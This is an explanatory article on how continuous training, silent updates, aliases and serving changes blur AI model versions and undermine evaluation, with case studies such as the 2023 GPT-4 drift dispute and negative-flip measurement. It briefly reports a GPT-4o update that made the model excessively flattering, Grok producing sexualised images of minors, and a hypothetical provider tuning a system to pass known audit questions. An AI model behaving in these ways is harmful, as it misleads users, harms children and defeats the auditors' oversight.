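# Continuous Training, Silent Updates and the Loss of Distinct AI Model Versions

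## What a model version is and why evaluation depends on it

A model version is a particular state of an AI model that its developer has named and released, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. People have mostly evaluated AI systems one version at a time. The developer tests a version before release, outside researchers publish scores for it, and the developer tries to do better with the next. Many deployed systems also change between versions. The company that runs a chatbot can swap the model behind it, rewrite its standing instructions or alter the server software without changing the chatbot's name. A change made without notice is a *silent update*. A company can also keep training a deployed model on its users' reactions, in which case the system never reaches a finished state.

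### From training run to chat product

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and has since described many of the steps it took to train, change and withdraw the model.

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called *weights*, which determine how it turns the text it receives into the text it produces. The weights start out as random values. In *pre-training*, the developer has the model predict each next fragment of an enormous body of text, and after every batch of predictions adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct fragments more probable. The result is a base model, which is fluent and broadly informed but about as likely to continue a question with more questions as to answer it.

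During training, the software saves copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*. Engineers keep them so that they don't lose the whole run in a crash and can compare different stages of training. A long run produces many checkpoints, and no mathematical criterion determines which one is the finished model, so someone at the company has to choose.

*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. OpenAI first fine-tunes the base model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to prompts, OpenAI rates the responses according to a set of reward signals, and training adjusts the model's weights to make higher-rated responses more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety,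 agreement with the company's published description of intended behaviour (the Model Spec) and whether users like the answer. The choice of signals and the importance given to each shape the assistant's behaviour, so post-training the same base model again with a different mix can produce a noticeably different assistant.

Customers reach the model in two ways. Software companies use the API, which lets their own programs send requests to the model and receive answers. Through the API, the provider usually offers a *snapshot*, a checkpoint that has a dated name and is meant not to change. OpenAI lists two for GPT-4o, `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` and `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`. An *alias* is an undated name that the provider can point to a different snapshot at any time.

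The other route is the chat product, where the company puts several components between the user and the weights. The *system prompt* is a block of instructions, usually hidden from the user, that the company places before the user's first message to set tone and rules. Default settings control things such as how long a model works on a problem before it answers. The product also has filters for harmful content, a memory of earlier conversations, tools such as web search, and often a router that decides which of several models gets the request. A *harness* is the software that supplies a model with its prompts, tools and memory. Harnesses are most visible in coding assistants, and OpenAI now also rents out the one from its assistant Codex as a service. *Configuration* means everything that shapes a hosted system's answers, including the weights.

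Changing any one part of the configuration can alter behaviour. In January 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company made GPT-5.2 Instant, then a ChatGPT model, more conversational by updating its system prompt. That month it also shortened the default thinking time of the related GPT-5.2 Thinking, because users seemed to prefer faster answers.

### Test, release, correct

In the familiar picture of AI development, a developer finishes a model, tests it, publishes a report on the tests, releases the model, learns from what happens and corrects its faults in the next one.

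OpenAI's procedure for ChatGPT in 2025 followed this picture fairly closely. OpenAI ran each candidate through standing sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Staff then spent time talking to it, a step they called "vibe checks". Safety tests, which could block a release, mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. For the most capable models, OpenAI also tested for severe dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and used red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to provoke bad behaviour. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which it gave the candidate to a small share of users and compared their ratings and usage with everyone else's.

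OpenAI publishes a *system card*, a report on its safety testing, for what it calls big new launches. Anthropic also publishes its system cards by model name, with one for Claude Opus 4.6 and another for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Smaller updates do not have to come with a card.

Testing continues after release. OpenAI concedes that its evaluations cannot predict every problem and that real-world use reveals subtler ones, such as a change of tone. On 3 March 2026, it introduced GPT-5.3 Instant, with changes to tone and conversational flow that it credited to user feedback. After thirteen more days of use, OpenAI adjusted the model again to cut teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…", but kept the name GPT-5.3 Instant.

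Three activities require a boundary between one model version and the next: attributing a test result to a system, comparing the system with its predecessor, and tracing a fault to the change that caused it.

If a laboratory finds that a chatbot refuses 98 of 100 dangerous requests, the finding applies to the configuration tested that day. Readers can apply it to the chatbot they use only if the configuration is the same or any differences don't affect the result. This is a practical worry for researchers. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked for a dated snapshot of the fast, non-reasoning variant of GPT-5 so that its behaviour would not change after results were published. The user did not need to see OpenAI's hidden system prompt, but did need it to stay fixed.

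A more recent case shows that an evaluation result can stop describing the model it names within days. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. On 25 September, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded their image understanding. Both names stayed the same. OpenAI advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations, which was good advice, but readers of a benchmark table that lists "GPT-6 Sol" without a date still could not tell whether the results predate the fix.

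Comparing two versions requires more, because the tester needs access to both at the same time. Old scores cover only the tests that were run then, and a new test can't be run on a version that is gone. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the loss of models for "ongoing and comparative studies" among the downsides of retirement. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models for the long term, and hopes to make them publicly available again at some point.

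A known boundary between versions makes faults easier to trace. If a problem began with a certain update, the cause is probably among the things that changed in it. The search may still be long, because one update can include many changes. OpenAI, for example, often tests many minor training adjustments separately and then combines them into one updated model. Without a known boundary, a customer who gets worse answers than last month cannot tell whether the weights, the system prompt, the servers or only the customer's own questions changed.

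The same boundary matters in the debate on AI risk. Some optimists argue that developers need not get alignment (making an AI system pursue what people intend) right at the first attempt, because they will correct its faults over many iterations. This depends on people being able to tell the iterations apart, since otherwise nobody can check whether a fault has gone or a new one has appeared.

### How the boundary weakened

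In the spring of 2023 many users suspected that OpenAI's models were getting worse. Logan Kilpatrick of OpenAI replied that the company did not change the API without telling customers: "The models are static there." In *Logan Kilpatrick (OpenAI)*, Willison (2023) noted that the reply did not mention ChatGPT, and suspected that OpenAI updated the chatbot much more often.

By May 2025 OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, each with new post-training, without changing the model's name. When it released one of them in August 2024, the company said on social media that users would like it but declined to specify how it differed (Digital Trends, *There's something strange about the latest update to ChatGPT*, 2024). OpenAI committed to announcing even subtle changes only after an April 2025 update made the model so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days.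 Its release notes now include short entries for many of these changes. Updates announced this way are not silent, but a sentence or two about "response style and quality" gives an outside tester little information.

The distinction Kilpatrick drew between the API and the chatbot has also weakened. OpenAI's updates to GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026 and to GPT-5.5 Instant in May applied to both ChatGPT and the API. The API now includes `chat-latest`, an alias for whatever model ChatGPT is using. OpenAI moved it to a new snapshot on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. On the model's page, *Chat Latest*, OpenAI says that snapshots let customers "lock in a specific version of the model", but in July 2026 the only snapshot listed there was `chat-latest` itself, so customers could not lock in a version. OpenAI recommends its other models for production use, which gives developers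 fair warning but is less help to researchers who want to study what ChatGPT's users get.

### What the providers' names mean now

On paper, Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* has the strictest rule. Every model ID refers to one fixed snapshot, and an updated model gets a new ID. Older IDs contain a date, as in `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`. They also had shorter aliases, which in 2025 Anthropic typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release. Anthropic dropped the date from the 4.6 generation on, so a name such as `claude-sonnet-4-6` looks like an alias but is a snapshot. Anthropic says customers commonly get this wrong.

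Anthropic undertakes not to update the "weights or configuration" of an existing model ID, but it uses "configuration" more narrowly than the definition above. It counts the request router, the safety classifiers (filters that look for harmful content) and the sampling logic, which picks each word from the model's probabilities, as serving infrastructure that may change. Anthropic calls the resulting differences occasional and minor, and tells customers that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause if a stable model ID starts to behave differently. But a new safety classifier may not be a minor change for someone who tested how the model refuses dangerous requests.

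Google is looser. In its documentation for the Gemini API, Google distinguishes four sorts of name:

- *stable* names, whose models "usually don't change";
- *preview* names, which customers may use in production but which Google can retire at two weeks' notice;
- *latest* names, aliases that Google switches to each new release after two weeks' notice by email;
- *experimental* names, which come with no assurance of stability.

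On 8 October 2026 Google deprecated `gemini-3.7-flash`, a model it had released for general use eight weeks earlier, and began to route all requests for it to `gemini-3.8-flash`. The same changelog entry announced that `gemini-3.5-flash` was deprecated and that requests for it would go to `gemini-3.6-flash`. A tester who ran a safety evaluation on `gemini-3.7-flash` on 7 October and repeated it two days later would have tested two different models under the same name. The rerouting is also hard to reconcile with Google's *Gemini deprecations*, which defines deprecation as an announcement that a shutdown will follow, and a shutdown as the point at which the model is completely off.

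Google Cloud customers use the same models under a separate policy, in which aliases move automatically to the latest stable model. In May 2026, the policy listed `gemini-2.5-pro` as both an alias and the stable version it pointed to, so customers could not tell from the name alone which of the two they were using.

Providers eventually retire even snapshots that never change. The periods below are each provider's stated minimums, though OpenAI reserves the right to move faster where safety or compliance requires it.

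| Provider | Notice before retirement | Later requests to the old name |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models; 3 months for specialised variants and image models; as little as 2 weeks for previews | Refused |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Fail |
| Google, Gemini API | 2 weeks for previews; no stated minimum for stable models | Fail after a shutdown, though Google sends some to a successor |
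| Google Cloud | No stated minimum; new access ends a month before retirement | Usually return an error |

Chat products retire models on a different schedule from APIs. When OpenAI removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued on their successors. GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but stayed in the API. On 14 October, OpenAI gave notice that it would also shut down the two dated snapshots on 14 January 2027. After that, an outside researcher who wants to repeat a test on them will have to ask OpenAI's sales team for dedicated capacity, which the company says it may be able to provide in some cases.

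## When a changed system is still the same model

A provider can keep a model's name after an important change or give it a new name after a trivial one. To judge whether an old test result still applies, people need to know which system was tested and what has changed since.

### What counts as a silent update

A silent update is a change to a hosted system's configuration that can alter its behaviour and comes without notice or a new model name. It can be unintentional. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that on 5 August 2025 a routing error began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, and that the company did not deploy a fix until 4 September. A change counts as a silent update even if nobody has measured a difference in behaviour, since otherwise nobody could classify it without testing it first.

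Notice of a change can reach some people and not others. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem, in its coding assistant Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company explained the reason to users in a dialog in the product. The change was not silent for those users, but someone who relied on an earlier test of Claude Code without using the product could easily have missed it.

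Silent updates can occur at every layer of the configuration. New weights have the widest reach, since further training can shift behaviour on any subject, as it did in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. A provider can also keep the trained weights but change their numerical precision, the number format in which the computer stores and multiplies them. Du, Khan and Zhou (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran six small models on identical hardware in BF16 and FP16, which both use 16 bits per number. Between 49% and 100% of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark, produced different text in the two formats. A tester who expected identical answers would have thought the model had changed, though the different text wasn't necessarily worse.

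The product around the weights changes more easily. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that told the model to keep its final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Together with other prompt changes, this made the assistant worse at coding, and Anthropic removed the line four days later. Earlier, from 26 March to 10 April, a fault in the harness kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some conversations, which made the assistant forgetful. Safety filters are also part of this layer, and a stricter filter can block answers that the model still writes.

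Routing and the serving software, further down the system, can also change how a model behaves. In August 2025, Anthropic had faults in both while the weights stayed the same. A routing error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, then 16% in the worst hour of 31 August, after a routine change to how the company spread traffic over its servers. A faulty setting on servers that used Google's TPU chips caused Claude to insert occasional Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

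### Variation without an update

Users also see changes in behaviour when the provider has changed nothing, most often because of sampling. A language model gives a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), and the serving software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Setting the *temperature* to zero makes the software always pick the most probable token, which should make the answers repeatable, but in practice they still vary.

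Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch. The batch size affects the order in which the software adds numbers, so an answer can depend on how busy the server is.

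The differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, compared two runs of the same model on the same question. In one, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one token differs, everything after it can differ too.

Engineers can remove this variation by fixing the order of the additions, but this slows inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% with its own serving software, compared with 61.5% in Thinking Machines Lab's earlier version. As long as providers prefer speed, a single changed answer is not evidence of an update, even at temperature zero.

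People may also start to use a system differently. In the autumn of 2025, users complained that OpenAI's coding assistant Codex had got worse. Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the Codex team had found no single large fault. More sessions had become so long that the software had to summarise the conversation and start again from the summary, and the team's tests confirmed that performance fell with each summary. Users had also connected more outside tools. But the team found smaller faults too, including a bug that could make the model switch language mid-sentence and that affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Changes in use and faults in the system each explained part of the decline, which is probably common.

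Personalisation gives users different answers because the product stores different memories for each of them. The provider hasn't updated anything, but a test on a new account may be a poor guide to what a long-standing user gets. An A/B test amounts to a silent update for users who are put in the test group without being told, while everyone else still has the old system.

Substitution, in which a company sells access to one model but serves a cheaper one, is a different problem from a silent update, in which the provider still regards the system as the model it advertised. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies how customers might detect substitution. The distinction is less clear when a company compresses its own model to save money and keeps the name. Whether that counts as substitution depends on what the company promised its customers.

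### Bound and unbound claims

A security audit of conventional software can cite a *hash*, a short string computed from the program's file. If any part of the file changes, so does the hash. Anyone can later compute the hash of their own copy to check whether it is the program that was audited. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that hosted AI systems have no equivalent and describe what would be needed.

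They start from the set S of all configurations that matter for some type of safety claim. A *resolution*, r, takes a name i and returns the configuration the name leads to, or the symbol ⊥ if it leads nowhere. With a hosted system the result can also depend on the context c of the request, such as the date, the user's region or the type of account, so they write

r(i; c) = s, where s is a configuration in S.

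A reference is *stable* over a set of contexts C if r(i; c) is the same configuration for every c in C. For example, a name can be stable for one customer over an afternoon but not across countries or over a year. A safety claim is *bound* if its reference is stable over all the contexts in which people are meant to use the claim and the name still refers to a configuration. Otherwise the claim is *unbound*, and later parties cannot reliably recover the system it was about.

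An unbound claim can still be true. In the earlier example, a laboratory finds that a system refused 98 of 100 dangerous requests. If the graders mistook some harmful answers for refusals and the true number was 80, the claim is false of the system they tested. If the graders were right but the provider replaced the safety filter a week later and kept the name, the claim is still true of the system they tested. But nobody outside the company can use that system any more, or tell whether the one they can use is the same. A second laboratory that repeats the test and counts 80 refusals can't tell whether the first laboratory made a grading error or the system changed.

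Ristea and Mavroudis apply this to xAI's chatbot Grok. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded that xAI fix the fault. Ristea and Mavroudis say it is still unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed as the fix. A regulator who doesn't know both can test whether Grok has the fault today, but can't establish what effect the fix had.

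Under this definition, every published claim about OpenAI's two dated GPT-4o snapshots will become unbound when the company shuts them down in January 2027, because their names will no longer give access to a model. This is odd, since readers will still know exactly which snapshots the claims were about, even though they won't be able to check the claims. Separate terms would be useful for systems that people cannot identify and systems that they can identify but no longer access.

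### What 69,600 fingerprints show

OpenAI's API can return a code called `system_fingerprint` with each response. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) defines it as an identifier for the current combination of model weights, infrastructure and other configuration options. It was meant to help customers get repeatable answers. They could fix the *seed*, a number that determines the random choices in sampling, and watch the fingerprint for changes on OpenAI's side. OpenAI expected its infrastructure updates to alter the fingerprint "a few times a year".

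Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 fingerprints from six OpenAI model names between 11 March and 10 May 2026. They sent the same prompt every time, in series of 100 requests, from one account in the United States, with a fixed seed and a temperature of zero. Each name received 11,600 requests, or about 190 a day.

| Model name | Share of responses with the commonest fingerprint | Distinct fingerprints |
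|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` | 18.8% | 37 |
| `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | 14.8% | 77 |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | 10.2% | 129 |
| `gpt-4o` | 10.4% | 137 |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | 8.4% | 163 |
| `gpt-4.1` | 7.2% | 223 |

Even the dated snapshots had dozens of fingerprints each. Only the timing of the requests varied, so the differences must have come from OpenAI's side.

According to OpenAI's documentation, the alias `gpt-4o` pointed to the August 2024 snapshot, and 121 of the alias's 137 fingerprints also appeared for that snapshot. The other two GPT-4o snapshots shared no fingerprints with any other model name. The fingerprint therefore seems to depend partly on the snapshot and partly on something that changes much more often.

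The different fingerprints probably come from differences in the serving configuration. A large provider runs a model on many groups of machines, with different hardware and software, and moves requests between them. If each combination has its own fingerprint, one unchanged snapshot will produce many. The data don't rule out changed weights, because the fingerprint covers both the weights and the configuration, and OpenAI doesn't publish which has changed. But it seems very unlikely that OpenAI would use 163 sets of weights in two months for a snapshot it presents as fixed.

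The study also gives no evidence that behaviour changed, because it counted codes and did not compare answers. A server can get a new code and keep giving the same answers. Answers can also differ when the code hasn't changed. In a 2023 demonstration by OpenAI, five requests with the same fingerprint, the same seed and a temperature of zero produced four different texts. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, warns customers that matching seeds and fingerprints don't guarantee matching responses.

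Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that none of the six names resolves stably enough for evaluation. This goes a little further than their data, because they define a reference as failing when a name leads to "materially different" configurations, and they did not test whether the differences behind the codes were material. They did establish that the fingerprint can't serve as a hash. A tester who recorded one fingerprint in March and found a different one in May would have learned almost nothing about whether the result still held. OpenAI has since deprecated the field and left it out of its newer Responses API, so testers who use that interface get no fingerprint.

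### Weights, configuration or behaviour

A company can keep a model's weights and rewrite its system prompt, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it added an instruction to keep answers short. Willison (2026) wrote that the models "were not to blame" for the decline in Claude Code, because the faults lay in the harness. That is correct if "model" means the weights. The changes did not affect Anthropic's API, but they did alter Claude Code, so earlier evaluations of it as a product were of a system that no longer existed.

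Tests measure the system a developer actually served, so even a bug fix can change what they measure. Such a fix seems less of a threat to identity because it brings the system closer to what the developer meant to offer. In September 2025 Anthropic replaced a faulty shortcut for finding the most probable tokens with an exact method. It said the correction could slightly change which tokens the software considers, and that in rare cases customers might want to readjust a sampling setting. Results from before the bug, during it and after the fix therefore describe slightly different systems.

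Moving the same weights to different hardware is harder to judge. Anthropic runs Claude on three makes of chip and aims for the same quality on each, which is a weaker standard than identical answers. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models in 12 set-ups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. At temperature zero and in BF16, one model's score had a standard deviation across the set-ups of 9 percentage points on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, but only 1 point on the much larger MATH500 benchmark. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers move the score a lot. Much of this variation may average out over a large enough test, but sometimes the hardware does make a system worse. OpenAI's Codex team found slight performance problems on some of its older machines and stopped using them.

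Restoring an old checkpoint raises the question of whether an earlier model can come back. After OpenAI rolled back the GPT-4o update in April 2025, ChatGPT again ran on the earlier weights. Tests from before the update apply to the restored system if the prompt, filters and serving software are also the same as before, or if the differences don't matter for the test. ChatGPT's users couldn't check this, because the name GPT-4o stayed the same throughout.

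If a model's identity depends on its weights, these cases are easy to decide. The rollback restores the earlier model, and the other changes leave the model the same. Anyone who holds a copy of the weights can also check them by hashing. The drawback is that, by this definition, Claude Code was unchanged during the weeks when it kept losing track of its own reasoning.

Identity by configuration catches all of these changes, but also far too many others. If every difference counts, `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` may have been 129 systems in two months, and most safety tests would be out of date before anyone had written up the results. Counting only material differences would require evidence about behaviour to decide which ones are material.

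Users and regulators care about behaviour, but tests only sample it. Anthropic tested its short-answer instruction for several weeks and saw no regression. A broader set of evaluations, run after users had complained, included one on which Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both did 3% worse. Defining a model by its behaviour also lets a provider cheat. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a company that learns which questions its auditors ask and tunes a new configuration to answer those questions as the old one did.

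The best definition of "the same model" depends on the claim being made. If testers find that a model knows how to make a dangerous pathogen, the finding should apply to any system with the same weights, because a new system prompt doesn't remove the knowledge. But a finding that a chatbot refuses to share that knowledge should apply only to the configuration tested, because a new filter can change the refusal rate. Laws that require a new assessment after a "substantial modification" have to make a similar distinction. Whichever definition testers use, they should record as much of the configuration as they can, because nobody can later judge whether a difference is harmless without knowing about it.

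### Hardware attestation

Outsiders can't see most of a hosted system's configuration. They can look for changes in the system's answers, but this gives only probabilistic evidence of whether the configuration has changed. If the provider cooperates, they can also use *attestation*, in which the hardware produces signed evidence of what it is running.

Attestation depends on a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a processor that protects code and data from outside access and alteration. In the design that Ristea and Mavroudis discuss, the provider loads the weights and the serving software into this environment, and the hardware produces a signed report of what was loaded. The system then signs each answer with a key tied to that report. A researcher who keeps the report from the day of a safety test can compare it with a later one without seeing the weights. The two reports will differ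 if the provider has changed any part of the configuration that they cover.

NVIDIA's recent data-centre chips support such environments, and Cai and colleagues describe the loss of speed as minimal. But Ristea and Mavroudis regard cost as the main obstacle, because a commercial service would also need extensive engineering and a key-management system that AI providers don't yet have.

Attestation also depends on trust. Customers no longer have to believe the provider's account of which model it runs, but as Cai and colleagues note, they have to trust the company that made the chip. They also have to trust the provider to set up the sealed environment properly. Ristea and Mavroudis concede that their design gives no protection against a provider that controls the whole attestation process. The provider also decides what goes into the sealed environment. If the router or the safety filter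 runs outside it, a change to either can give users a different system without changing the attestation report.

A complete report would bring back the problem of the 129 fingerprints. Every harmless change to the software would produce a new report, and someone would still have to decide which differences matter for a given safety claim. Attestation can show that a system is the same one an auditor tested, but not whether the audit still holds when the reports differ.

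*AEX* (2026) proposes a more modest scheme that works with existing APIs but does not try to prove which model ran. This makes it easier to deploy but less useful to an auditor. Full attestation still requires the provider's cooperation, so no one can obtain it if the provider refuses, including a researcher who suspects that provider of changing a model without saying so.

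## Behaviour change, capability loss and regression

When users complain that a model has got worse, as they did about GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude Code in 2026, they can mean three things. The model may answer differently from before (a change in behaviour), be unable to do something it once could (a loss of capability), or do worse at a job that a particular user needs done (a regression for that user). A coding model that starts putting a friendly sentence before its code has changed its behaviour without losing any capability. Someone who reads the code will hardly notice, but a program that runs the model's answers directly may crash.

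### The GPT-4 dispute of 2023

In July 2023, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm the complaints about GPT-4. The researchers sent the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and of the older GPT-3.5. In one task, they gave the models 500 numbers and asked whether each was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, which Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* described as "a complete reversal in apparent accuracy".

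Both versions were dated snapshots that OpenAI offered side by side through its API, so the study measured the difference between two versions and is weaker evidence about silent updates. It is relevant to silent updates mainly for people who used GPT-4 through an alias rather than a dated name.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) soon pointed out a flaw in the prime number test. All 500 numbers were prime, so a model would score 100% by always answering "yes" and zero by always answering "no". They ran the same models on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed that a number was prime, and the June version almost always guessed that it was composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. They thought that none of the four versions usually did the calculation.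 In one answer, the March GPT-4 listed the primes it needed to try as divisors of 19,997 and then gave an answer without dividing by any of them. On this reading, GPT-4's default guess had changed, and the choice of test numbers made this look like a lost ability.

Chen and colleagues later revised the study and added composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, roughly chance level, while GPT-3.5 still improved. The fall was much smaller than in the original study, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that all the versions were equally bad. The two teams' results probably differ because they used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out every number with a factor below 30, so that a model couldn't take shortcuts such as checking the last digit. The revised study included numbers like 16,450, which the March GPT-4 correctly rejected because it is even. The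 March version could probably spot easy composites and guessed at the hard ones.

A second mathematics task in the revised study shows more clearly what had changed. Chen and colleagues asked 500 questions about how many "happy numbers" there were in a short interval, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1.

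| GPT-4's accuracy on happy numbers | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| With the instruction | 83.6% | 35.2% |

Without the instruction, the June version did slightly better than the March version. When given the instruction, the March version wrote out its working but the June version mostly didn't, and the average answer shrank from 2,163 characters in March to 10 in June. Whether the June version had lost the ability to reason aloud, or had only stopped doing so in response to this wording, depends on whether another wording would have brought the reasoning back. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor said that users needed "slightly different prompts" to get the capability out of the model. That may well be right, but their test on primes can't establish it, because they believed that no version was really calculating there.

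GPT-4's apparent decline at coding came from a change in formatting. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy programming problems, told them to generate only code, and submitted the unedited answers to a website that runs and checks them. The website accepted 52% of GPT-4's answers in March and 10% in June. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which make it display neatly in a chat window but stop it from running. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the original study never checked whether the code itself was correct. The revised study reports that, with the marks removed, GPT-4 solved 52% of the problems in March and 70% in June.

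GPT-4 had therefore become better at programming, at least on these problems, and worse at following the instruction to write only code. Software that ran the answers directly would have gone from 26 working programs to 5. A change in formatting had the opposite effect on a program that used GPT-4 to look up answers on Wikipedia. Its score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, at least partly because the March version had found correct answers but presented them in a format the program couldn't read.

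None of this settled why so many users were unhappy. Willison (2023) thought it more likely that they were noticing flaws that had always been there, now that the novelty had worn off. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that possibility but suggested that users might also be unhappy because they had put a lot of effort into finding prompts that worked, and a change in behaviour can break them even if the model is just as capable.

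### Whether an update can remove a capability

Narayanan and Kapoor also had a general reason to doubt that GPT-4 had lost any ability. A model gets its capabilities from pre-training, which is so expensive that developers don't repeat it for an update. They fine-tune the model instead, which is cheap enough to do often and mostly affects which capabilities the model displays. An update should therefore change how a model behaves without removing its capabilities.

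Later work suggests that this is too optimistic. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven open models on legal and medical material and compared each with its original on 28 benchmarks. They separately measured what a model can do with ideal prompting, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions. One 80-billion-parameter model, trained further on legal data, looked stable on the usual tests, gaining 0.4% in general knowledge and 0.7% in instruction following. But its performance across languages, which they count as part of what a model can do, fell by 16.4%. They also note that post-training now sometimes uses as much data as early pre-training did, so the distinction between a compute-heavy stage that creates abilities and a lighter one that only adjusts behaviour is weaker than it was in 2023.

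A benchmark can't prove that fine-tuning has removed an ability, because the model might have done better with prompts the benchmark didn't include.

### Negative flips

In the 2023 study, GPT-4's score on a set of visual puzzles also rose, from 24.6% in the March version to 27.2% in the June version, but the June version failed some puzzles that the March version had solved. A new failure on an item the old version got right is called a *negative flip*, and an update can cause many of them even when the average score improves.

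Suppose that a developer tests two versions of a model on 1,000 questions, and that the results are as follows.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 660 | 40 |
| **Old version wrong** | 60 | 240 |

Suppose the old version of a model answers 700 of 1,000 test questions correctly and the new version answers 720. The developer can truthfully announce that accuracy has risen by 2 percentage points. But if the new version gets 40 questions wrong that the old one got right, it is worse for a customer who depended on those answers.

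The measure comes from image recognition. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the *negative flip rate* as the number of negative flips divided by the total number of items, which is 4% in this example. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use the same name for the share of previously correct items that the new version gets wrong, here 40 out of 700, or 5.7%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) introduced the "negative flip impact", which is the share of the new version's errors that the old version didn't make, here 40 out of 280, or 14%. Published rates are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

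Yan and colleagues found that flips occur even when the new model is no more accurate than the old one. They compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random initial weights. Both had an accuracy of 78.3%, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those disagreements were negative flips, replacing one copy with the other would introduce errors on about one image in 20 without improving overall accuracy.

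A developer can avoid negative flips by releasing the old model again, so the difficulty is to reduce them while still improving the model. Yan and colleagues trained the new model to imitate the old one's outputs, with extra weight on examples the old one got right. In a test with a second classifier, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the new model's overall error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%.

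*MUSCLE*, by Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues at Apple (2024), extended the idea to language models. They argue that people learn what a model is good at and have to relearn it after every update. They also count cases where both versions are wrong in different ways, since a user may have found a way to work around the old mistake. Their remedy is to train a small set of additional weights for the new model. These weights learn from the new model wherever they already predict the correct next token, and from the old model wherever they don't. This reduced negative flips by up to 40%, for example in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. Similar work continues on image classifiers, where *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) deals with updates that add new categories.

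### Flips between recent models

Commercial language models still produce negative flips, sometimes very many. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had successive models grade the relevance of search results from 0 to 3, and counted a grade as correct only if it exactly matched a human assessor's. When they replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini and kept the same simple prompt, 28.0% of the grades went from right to wrong.

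Yu and colleagues describe the 28% loss as a share of the correct grades given by the older model, GPT-4o mini, but it must be a share of all grades. Accuracy fell by 20 points on one collection of queries (from 56% to 36%) and by 21 points on the other (from 60% to 39%). Losing 28% of the correct grades would have lowered accuracy by at most 17 points. The newer model got wrong nearly half of the grades that GPT-4o mini had got right.

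The same update raised accuracy with a different prompt, which has the model check the text against a list of questions before grading it. Accuracy went from 39% to 45% on the first collection and from 50% to 51% on the second, although 11.5% of the grades still went from right to wrong. Whether GPT-5 mini is a better or worse grader than its predecessor therefore depends on the prompt. Smaller updates seem to do less damage. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, only 2.3% of the grades went from right to wrong with the simple prompt.

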